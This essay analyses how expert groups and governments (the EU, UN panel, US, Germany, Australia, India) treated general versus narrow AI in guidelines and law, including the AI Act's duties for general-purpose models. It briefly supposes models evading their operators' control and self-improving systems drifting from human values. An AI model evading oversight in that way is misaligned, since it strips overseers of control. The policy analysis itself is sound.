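The European group had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft and three more to revise it. It met nine times in person. The members wanted to test their checklist for developers on a few real uses before publishing, but ran out of time. They published it untested, although it was the part of the guidelines that experience could have improved most.

The group had no measurements of general AI to work from. Its draft used an argument from risk assessment, that a very improbable event can deserve attention if the harm would be great enough. Members who accepted this could still disagree about whether AGI was improbable or impossible, and no evidence available in 2018 could settle that. The group asked the public for help, and more than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. According to Smuha, they were as divided over AGI as the members.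 They also disagreed about the draft's tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) warned that a negative tone might put European students off careers in AI, and that Europe would have little influence over AI ethics worldwide unless it led in developing and adopting the technology.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked even faster. By its own account, it first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and released its report on July 1, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report is restricted to existing research, and researchers have published much more about chatbots than about systems nobody has built. A faithful synthesis will therefore contain little about AGI, whether or not AGI is close. The panel recognises a version of this problem in what it calls an evidence dilemma, where it may be too late to act by the time there is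 clear evidence. It has since published thematic briefs, including one on loss of control and one on AI capacity.

### How the European draft changed

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns", which opened with a warning that the members had not agreed on it. The subsection acknowledged that all current AI was specific to one domain and that its future scenarios were speculative. These scenarios were artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that the draft included the last scenario because nothing would guarantee that a system designing its own more powerful successor would stay aligned with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The draft proposed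 spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

The final guidelines of April 2019 dropped this argument and no longer explained why a self-improving system might be dangerous. They kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which called for regular assessments because the possible impact was high and the developments uncertain. AGI appeared only in a footnote to that paragraph, which noted that some considered AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence to be examples of such concerns, while many others believed these to be unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the whole section had disappeared apart from the footnote, which is a slight exaggeration, since the paragraph survived.

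The members also fought over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment.

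The final text uses the words "concerns" and "tensions" instead of setting non-negotiable red lines. In slides dated 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) described the outcome as "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and called the guidelines strongly industry-dominated.

Smuha's account gives some grounds for a milder verdict. The final guidelines state that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may trade them off against other goals. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is a kind of prohibition, but the guidelines don't list what is prohibited, and the organisation that wants to build the system judges whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

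Industry pressure explains the removal of the red lines, at least according to two members, but it explains the change to the AGI passage much less well. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Smuha writes that the group argued about AGI until the last hour of its last meeting, and that members' positions often did not follow the interests they represented. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but disagreed over whether AGI was one. None of the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list concerned general AI, so a group with no industry members might have kept all four and still put AGI in a footnote.

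### Recording dissent

Any member of the European group could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion instead, but none did. Metzinger signed, then criticised the guidelines in a newspaper article, calling them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though also the best in the world on the subject, and writing that their substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes the article at length. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, and shared the disappointment. The official record includes none of this criticism, only a footnote about what "some" and "many others" think, which gives no names, numbers or reasons.

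The UN panel's disclaimer has a similar effect. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The 40 members come from very different countries and probably could not have published anything in three months otherwise. But if, say, six of them thought the passages on loss of control were overstated, a government could not learn that from the disclaimer.

The *International AI Safety Report* instead states the disagreement as a finding. Digital Scholarship's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists the interim version's main points, including that experts disagree about whether to expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, and that researchers dispute whether AI had made significant progress on basic problems such as causal reasoning. If the European group had written its footnote this way, readers would have known what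 the two sides disagreed about and could have checked a few years later which was right.

The *International AI Safety Report* can acknowledge disagreement among its experts more easily because it leaves the decision to governments and can be completed without consensus. A committee that has to recommend a single course loses authority each time it admits to a split, so it has a motive to use vaguer wording. The drawback of the report's approach is that a minister still has to write a budget when the forecasts of AI progress range from slow to extremely rapid.

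Governments should also be careful about treating these documents as independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is the first-named author of the Singapore Consensus. If all three treat general-purpose AI as the main subject, that partly reflects his view of what matters. He may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent bodies would be.

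### What governments do with the advice

The European Commission welcomed the guidelines on the day they appeared, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Organisations tested the checklist until December 2019, and the group published a revised version as a self-assessment tool in July 2020. In its second document, of June 2019, the group went further than in the guidelines and asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

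When the Commission set out its plans for legislation in a White Paper in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that it had not listened to its own experts, as Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports. Metzinger had warned of "ethics washing", in which companies promote a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent regulation. The guidelines did not prevent legislation, but it is harder to say whether they delayed it. The AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring and restricts face recognition by the police, which covers part of what Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed. Its duties for the most capable general-purpose models also cover loss of control, which the Commission's experts had been unable to agree to include in the main text of the guidelines five years earlier.

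### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission shows how a committee's mandate can push in the other direction. Congress created it in 2000 to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect American security. Party leaders in Congress appoint its 12 members, few of whom are AI researchers. A body with this task will naturally see AI as a contest between two countries.

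In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission first recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for and acquire AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It was therefore asking the state to build something well beyond today's general-purpose models, based on evidence that was mostly about current competition.

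Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. The report itself described Chinese investment and ambition across several emerging technologies, including AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that month, in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that this did not show the Chinese government to be racing for AGI in particular. A country can spend heavily on AI for factories and hospitals without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at everything.

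The commission's analogy to the Manhattan Project is awkward on this point. Scientists urged the American government to start that project largely because they feared a German atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raised a different objection. It argued that a project on this scale would be impossible to hide, and that rivals who believed the project might give the United States lasting dominance would try to sabotage it rather than wait. If Helberg was right about China, this objection is stronger, because a rival that takes AGI seriously has more reason to interfere. Helberg's historical argument has another gap because it concerns technologies that their owners could control, and whether anyone could control AGI is one of the main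 points in dispute.

### Forecasts as evidence

Committees that can't agree on whether AGI is realistic often turn to forecasts of when it will arrive. Two from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events in general. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

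The same person could give both answers without contradiction. A sufficiently good narrow system might make a great discovery in chemistry, since that requires much less breadth than outperforming the best lawyers, accountants, editors and air traffic controllers all at once. AlphaFold's developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The figures also measure different things. The 91% is a share of people, not a probability, so an employee who thought the odds were 55% counts the same as one who felt certain. The dates of 2047 and 2050 are conditional, because the institute asked its panel to assume that the milestone comes this century. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and their median date is 2050 if it happens, then their chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. A committee that reported "experts expect it by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

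The Anthropic employees who answered the survey may have seen models that the public has not, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, many of them stand to gain financially if that belief is right, and they may be more enthusiastic than colleagues who didn't respond. The survey is still more useful than this suggests, because staff and public largely agreed on what AI could already do. They differed about how fast it would improve, so showing people more demonstrations of current products might not close the gap. The institute's panel has less at stake, but it answered in April and May, before the autumn's models were released.

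A labour ministry could reasonably conclude from the panel's dates that it should prepare for the automation of office work without assuming that all of it will happen within one parliament. A science ministry could conclude from the Anthropic survey that people close to the technology expect major discoveries soon, and might check whether its laboratories could test that many new ideas. A committee can't learn from either forecast when general systems will become dangerous, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or evade its operators' control, long before it outperformed nine in ten accountants. Committees also can't tell how much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the wording of the questions and how much from the choice of people until someone puts both questions to the same people.

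## Guidelines written for narrow AI: the United States, Germany and the European Union

When the US-China commission asked Congress in 2024 to fund a race for AGI, it departed from an older official view that general AI was too remote to plan for. Between 2016 and 2021, the US government, the German government and the European Commission each treated AI as a collection of tools for particular jobs. This caused few problems for the two governments because their documents were not binding. But the European Commission was drafting a law, and within seven months the member states were trying to fix it.

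### The American case for waiting

The Obama administration published the fullest statement of the older view, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016. The council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, defined general AI as a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between such a system and the narrow AI of the day. The report's covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

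The council expected general AI to take a long time because each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to extend the solution for one problem to all of them had made little progress. The field had also advanced more slowly than expected before. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

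The council concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Its argument did not depend entirely on the forecast, because it held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones.

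The council's argument is right for some policies. Secure computers, better testing methods and officials who understand machine learning are worth having in either case. The argument fails for measures that only make sense if general AI may be close, such as requiring developers to report large training runs in advance, or stopping some of them. A government that expects general AI in five years might have reason to pay for such a system, but one that expects it in 30 years does not. The council limited its claim to the near and medium term but did not indicate when that term would end.

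The forecast was less certain than the covering letter suggests. Later in the report, the council cited a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, anyone who accepted both the council's forecast for 2036 and the survey's even odds for 2040 would have to put at least 40 percentage points of probability into four years. The council reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. But it also cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. That finding should also have made the council less confident that general AI would not arrive within 20 years.

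The council recommended more federal money for basic and long-term AI research, without limiting it to narrow systems. It advised regulators to start with their existing rules and adapt them where AI changed the risk. Its main examples were self-driving cars and drones. The Federal Aviation Administration had just allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, and planned to relax these limits as safety data came in. This is a good way to regulate a narrow system, because the agency knows what a drone does and who is flying it. No agency has an equivalent role for a large language model, because the same model may draft a contract for one customer and give medical advice to another.

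In case it was wrong, the council asked officials to watch for milestones that might show general AI approaching. The researchers it consulted suggested three kinds. The first was a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house. The second was a single method that replaced several. The third was transfer learning, in which a model trained for one task quickly picks up others. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then more easily learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

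By 2020, large language models were doing this kind of thing, and the transformer, a neural network design, was spreading from translation to images and proteins. The 20-year forecast runs until 2036, so it is too early to judge. But two of the three warning signs appeared within about five years, and the only action the council had attached to them was reporting to senior officials and perhaps the public. The council had also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training compute.

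### Germany chooses "weak" AI

Two years later, Germany also chose to focus on narrow AI, but did not rely on a forecast to do so. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) divides AI researchers into two groups. In the English version, "strong" AI means systems with intellectual capabilities equal to or greater than those of people, and "weak" AI means solving specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government based its strategy on the weak approach. The German version in the Bundestag's records differs slightly, defining strong AI as the thesis that machines *can* equal or surpass people. On that reading, the government was choosing which school of research to build on, not which products to permit or forbid.

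The choice could still have affected funding. The government intended to spend about €3 billion on the strategy by 2025, including on at least 100 new professorships and help for small and medium-sized firms. While the strategy was in preparation, members of parliament asked which definition of AI the government was using, particularly for setting the limits of its funding programmes. In its written answer to the Bundestag, the government pointed to AI that solves practical problems. This favours applied work and is the closest the definition comes to a restriction.

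The strategy's restriction to weak AI was loose even as a limit on funding. It lists five fields under weak AI: machine-checked proofs, systems that store expert knowledge, pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction between people and machines. Pattern recognition includes machine learning in general, and human-machine interaction includes the analysis of language. The list therefore covered the technology that later produced general-purpose models, even though the government had ruled out pursuing strong AI. A team that wanted to train a large language model in 2019 could have applied under either of these two fields, provided it described the project as a way to solve a specific problem.

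The definition also gives no argument that strong AI would be dangerous. The strategy's purpose was largely industrial, to move AI from German laboratories into German companies, and weak AI was a reasonable subject for that. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the strategy today as evidence that Germany decided against general AI. An undated OECD policy entry, *Nationale Strategie fur Kunstliche Intelligenz*, describes AISI Deutschland, a national centre for evaluating frontier models, which suggests that the German government's interest is no longer limited to weak AI.

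### A law without a place for general models

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned a few practices, placed heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, required some transparency about chatbots and deepfakes, and left almost everything else alone. Which rules applied to a system depended mostly on its intended purpose.

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a program that ranks job applicants, using another company's large language model. Ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, so the draft would have required the firm to document the training data, test the program's accuracy, and arrange for people to oversee it. The model's developer had no particular use in mind, so it would have had no such duties, even though only the developer knew what data the model had learned from.

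The member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the problem that autumn. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed the first fix. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from November, explains that anyone who gives a general-purpose system an intended purpose and sells it for that purpose should count as its provider. The presidency reasoned that the original developer may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies. That is true, but the recruitment firm has just as little influence over how the developer trained the model.

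The accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), went further and said that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose at all. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* reads this as removing every general-purpose system from the law, which is correct for the systems as their developers sold them. But a system came back within the law once a company marketed it for a high-risk use, and the burden of complying then fell entirely on that company. In the same progress report, the presidency recorded worries that small businesses could not afford to comply, yet the recruitment firm would usually be much smaller than the developer of its model.

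France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text of May deleted the Slovenian article and brought into scope any general-purpose system that might be used in a high-risk way. The system's developer would have some of the duties of a high-risk provider, so that companies along the chain shared the work fairly and the recruitment firm could expect help.

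The Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the French idea but postponed the details. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Commission would adapt the duties through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it can adopt without a new law. This allowed specialists to fit the rules to a technology that ministers barely knew, but it left companies unable to tell what they would have to do. A developer could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. A company that knew recruiters were using its model could not honestly rely on that exclusion, but an official would have had to show that it knew.

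### Parliament turns to the model

The European Parliament voted on its amendments in June 2023, when tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT. It added duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, check their data, test the model throughout development and register it in an EU database. If the model generated text or images, they would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

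The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, compares the governments' position with Parliament's. The governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements. Parliament wanted to regulate the models before anyone built them into a product, and to put the requirements in the law itself. The presidency thought, probably rightly, that both sides had similar concerns, but Parliament's version dealt with the missing information more directly, because a developer would have to produce documentation whether or not it expected recruiters among its customers. Its weakness was that the main duties were much the same for a modest model from a university spin-off as for GPT-4.

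### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued mainly that risk comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Rules for models, in their view, would conflict with the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act. They also feared that untested rules would hold back European developers that were just starting to compete. Two such developers were Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies that trained their own large models. The three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first.

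The strongest part of the paper is its argument for regulating use, since a model can do harm only when someone runs it. The American council had made essentially the same argument for cars and drones. But regulating the recruitment firm's use of a model still requires facts about the model, and a voluntary model card might not contain the ones the firm needs. The argument is weaker still for deliberate misuse. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is committing a crime and will not comply with rules on use. Only the developer is in a position to test beforehand whether the model can give such help and to add safeguards.

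The economic worry is harder to dismiss. Large American companies could pay for compliance staff more easily than Mistral could. But this is a reason to vary the duties with the size or capability of the model, and the three governments also opposed a two-tier system in their paper. Two of them had a company to protect, although that interest does not make them wrong.

By 28 November, the Spanish presidency had moved towards them. Its note of that date described its proposed duties as "very limited" and let developers meet them by following an approved code of practice or showing compliance in another way. Every provider would have to evaluate its models, document them, give information to companies that built on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the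 models against theft or tampering. The draft said these models needed separate treatment because their outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases the models. The concept of intended purpose rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that a provider can describe in advance what its product is for.

The three governments were still withholding support that week, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament nonetheless reached a deal on the whole Act in talks that began on 6 December. The final law is lighter on the lower tier than the note was, requiring evaluations only from providers of models with systemic risk. It also widened the upper tier by lowering the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 ×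 10²⁵, so under the November threshold, compute alone might not have placed any model in the upper tier at first. The note had also proposed treating a model as a systemic risk once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. In the Act, a model's reach is only one criterion for designation.

### What applies in December 2026

The final Act allows general-purpose models but imposes duties on their providers. A developer needs no licence to train or sell one. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and information duties. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, including by deliberately trying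 to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can make them withdraw a model from the market.

The Digital Omnibus, the simplification package set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left these duties unchanged but postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, the main focus of the original draft.

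| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| The same duties for older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks, systems already on sale before that date | 2 December 2026 |
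| Bans on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

The developer of a recent model already owes the recruitment firm information about that model, but the firm's own duties as a high-risk provider are a year away. If the firm puts its program on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, those duties may never apply to it. However, if a public authority is meant to use the program, the firm must comply by August 2030. Laws on data protection and discrimination bind the firm in the meantime.

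The AI Act began as a law about particular uses and did not provide for general models, but it currently regulates them more fully than it regulates most of the narrow systems it was written for. The European Union gives practical reasons for delaying the rules for narrow systems, mainly that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lawmakers had not decided that narrow systems were safer. The rules for general models avoided this delay partly because a single office in Brussels enforces them and a code of practice is used in place of the standards.

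Before the package, the Commission could approve such a code by implementing act, which gave it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to show compliance, so the change is smaller than it may appear. Most leading Western developers had signed the July 2025 code, though Meta refused. The three governments eventually got a version of their codes, but one backed by binding duties and fines.

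The Commission's AI Office gained more power than it lost. For the AI products it oversees, which now include those built into very large online platforms and search engines, it can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. It is unclear whether the office has enough specialists to use these powers. The regulation calls for adequate resources but sets no budget or staffing level.

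### Australia proposes and withdraws

Australia considered a similar step and decided against it. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It wanted them to apply to all general-purpose models, arguing that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, but asked the public whether a narrower threshold would be better. In November a Senate committee on the adoption of AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses, with a list that explicitly included general-purpose models such as large language models.

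Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk would solve the problem of intended purpose, but it would put a small model that summarises meeting notes in the same class as a frontier model. The EU's two tiers avoid this, but they rely on a threshold that goes out of date.

The Australian government adopted neither version. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 set the mandatory guardrails aside and relied on existing laws, which it regarded as strong and largely technology-neutral, together with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. In August, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had urged it to pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. The commission's advice resembled the American advice of 2016, but it came when general-purpose models were already in wide use. Under the plan, a recruiter who used a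 language model to rank applicants would be subject to discrimination law if the rankings were biased, but would gain no right to learn from the developer how it had trained the model.

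## Advice to build narrow systems first: India and the UN scientific panel

India decided against a separate AI law a month before Australia did, but its government also published advice to build narrow systems first, while leaving general systems lawful. The American council of 2016 had set general AI aside because it seemed remote. By 2026 the Indian government could no longer argue this, so its case for narrow systems is about money, chips, electricity and water.

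*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26, gives the fullest version of the advice to build narrow systems first. The Survey, which the finance ministry presented to parliament in January 2026, is an annual review by the ministry's economists and is not binding, even on the ministry.

### What India is short of

The chapter distinguishes the few companies that train frontier models from the many that build applications. Training a frontier model takes capital, data, energy and advanced chips, and export restrictions on the best chips make this harder for India. Closing the gap would carry "prohibitive fiscal costs", and the same money could fund systems for particular fields.

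According to World Bank figures in the Survey, high-income countries had 73% of the world's data centres in June 2025, China 11% and India 3%. These are shares of sites, so they only roughly indicate computing power. Water may be the tighter limit, since an AI data centre can use up to 2 million litres a day and India's groundwater is already under strain. Data centres can also destabilise the power grid. In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, and operators narrowly avoided a regional blackout.

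India's institutions are also less ready than those of richer countries. Useful data is scattered across incompatible datasets, private companies do little basic AI research, and many workers have no safety net if software replaces them. The chapter therefore proposes a council that would sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills and laws are in place.

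The Survey's economists simulated ten years of data-centre expansion to see which shortage would last longest. In each quarter, an operator might be waiting for finance, a grid connection or GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. The baseline assumed that Indian demand grew 24% a year and new power took three years to arrive. Finance was the main constraint at first, but the chip shortage soon became more important and lasted for most of the decade. Another run assumed plentiful finance and 32% annual demand growth. Operators spent two fewer quarters short of finance, but then had to wait for chips.

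The economists call this a stress test rather than a forecast, and they partly assumed its main result. In the model, operators have only a chance of obtaining chips and must wait a minimum time for delivery, so money alone can't eliminate the delays. A finance minister can learn from this that subsidies will not buy much capacity if suppliers ration chips. The simulation does not compare narrow models with general ones, and the shortage would also delay a narrow system that needed a data centre.

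The rest of the argument is about dependence on foreign companies. Users of a proprietary model cannot see what data it was trained on or know when its owner has changed it. If such models run inside India's power grid, armed forces and public services, foreign governments gain the kind of leverage they already have through semiconductors and critical minerals. The chapter concludes that the riskiest position is to be a passive consumer of foreign AI.

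### Small, narrow and open

The Survey recommends a "bottom-up" strategy, in which start-ups, universities and public agencies build tools for their own fields while the state supplies shared data, computing power and a common code repository. It gives examples already in use:

- Thermal cameras screen for breast cancer in southern India, and portable devices screen for oral cancer in the east.
- Software in Bengaluru monitors water use and finds leaks.
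- Sensors in the Himalayas feed models that warn of landslides.
- Agricultural networks have improved prices and market access for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states.
- A pilot in Pimpri-Chinchwad monitors learning in 18 classrooms across three schools.

These examples show that narrow tools are affordable and that people use them, but are weaker evidence of how well the tools work. The chapter reports no rates of missed cancers or false alarms. It reports that the school pilot made pupils more engaged and teachers more focused, but 18 classrooms are too few to separate the effect of the software from the effect of being watched.

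The recommendation also combines properties that do not always go together. "Small" refers to the number of parameters and the computing power a model needs, not to its range of tasks. Llama 2 7B is small but general, while ESM3, the protein model with 98 billion parameters, is large but narrow. A "sector-specific" system is not necessarily narrow either, because a farming assistant that answers any question a farmer might ask may well run on a general language model.

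| Part of the Survey's argument | Property it depends on |
|---|---|
| Spend on systems for particular fields instead of chasing the frontier | Narrow |
| Use less power, water and data-centre capacity | Small |
| Run on phones and personal computers, so that sensitive data stays local | Small |
| Screen for cancer, find leaks and warn of landslides | Narrow |
| Avoid being locked in to a foreign supplier | Open |
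| First phase of the roadmap: "application- or sector-specific, small and open-weight models" | Small and open, and narrow or sector-specific |

This matters for the claim about phones, because the memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has, not how many tasks it does. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold, while one with 105 billion takes up more than 52 gigabytes, which is too much.

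Most of the economic case for narrow models applies to small models in general, since a small general model also saves water and chips. Narrowness helps less directly, because a small model has less capacity to spread across tasks and developers often make it good enough to use by restricting it to one job. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would need to require narrowness itself, because a small open model can still be general.

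The Survey proposes extra duties for companies that process Indian personal data on a large scale, and lists training general-purpose models as one trigger. These companies would have to keep a copy of the data in India, let regulators trace its use, and obey orders to delete data, retrain a model or suspend it. Start-ups and developers of Indian "sovereign" models would have lighter duties. The aim is to oversee the data and keep some of its value in India, rather than to guard against dangers from generality itself. The chapter's firmest limits apply to uses such as predictive policing, facial recognition and inferring emotions, all of which a narrow system can perform.

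### What the Governance Guidelines add

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) deal mainly with regulation. An advisory group set up in 2023 had a subcommittee write a first draft, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published for comment in January 2025. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions and in July appointed a committee to review them and write the final text, which appeared in November.

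Three members of the subcommittee also sat on the drafting committee, including its chair, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, so they helped judge objections to their own draft. The other members included officials, a law-firm partner and a policy fellow. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, lists Kalika Bali as a researcher at Microsoft Research India, while the annex to the Guidelines lists her as an adviser to the government's IndiaAI programme. Both may be accurate, but listing both roles together would help readers check members' interests.

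The committee's mandate was to promote innovation and adoption while reducing risks, and to help Indian companies compete. That left it little room to advise against building something. One of its seven principles is that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint".

India's guidelines place no separate duties on general-purpose models. India will regulate applications through existing laws and regulators, not "the underlying technology itself". The guidelines discuss foundation models, which the glossary defines as large models for general tasks, mainly as something for the state to support. The introduction compares AI as a whole to electricity and calls it a "general-purpose technology", a term that here includes narrow systems. The committee encourages "lightweight" models to save resources, but this preference concerns only their size,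 not how general they are.

One of the committee's examples shows why narrow systems also need rules. Indian law forbids tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because families have used them for sex-selective abortion. Software that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex even if its developer built it for another purpose. The committee asks the government to review the law for this gap.

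The Guidelines list loss of control among the main risks of AI. They recommend human review at critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow, as in high-speed trading. These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power company, but they do little about a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is still training it. Rules limited to applications are weakest at that stage. The committee allows for stricter rules later, including new laws if capabilities and risks justify them.

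### Public money for general models

The Indian government was already paying for general models while its economists advised against trying to match the most advanced ones. A 2026 white paper by Jain and Thakur, of the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, describes the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. About 44% of that is for computing power. A call for foundation models drew 506 proposals by April 2025. The government chose four teams at first and added eight in September.

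The Guidelines give the terms for the first four. The state covers up to 25% of a team's computing costs, with 40% of that support given as a grant and 60% in return for shares. A start-up that spends ₹1 billion on computing can receive at most ₹100 million as a grant and ₹150 million as investment, and has to find the other ₹750 million itself.

Some of the resulting models are general. Sarvam AI launched a language model with 105 billion parameters at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Soket AI is developing one with about 120 billion. Other funded projects focus on speech, science or medical reasoning. Jain and Thakur call Indian foundation models "a strategic priority", though their paper is not formal policy. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), sets the equally ambitious goal of building "the full AI stack".

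This is mostly consistent with the Survey's advice, because a general model need not be a frontier model. The Survey argues against making foundation models the centrepiece of the strategy, but it does not call for the government to stop funding them, and it predicts in a footnote that the current projects will yield useful know-how. The Mission's computing budget of roughly half a billion dollars has to serve hundreds of users over five years, while developing a single leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions. India is paying for modest general models, which Jain and Thakur expect to serve as a base for smaller models that developers then adapt to farming, health or education.

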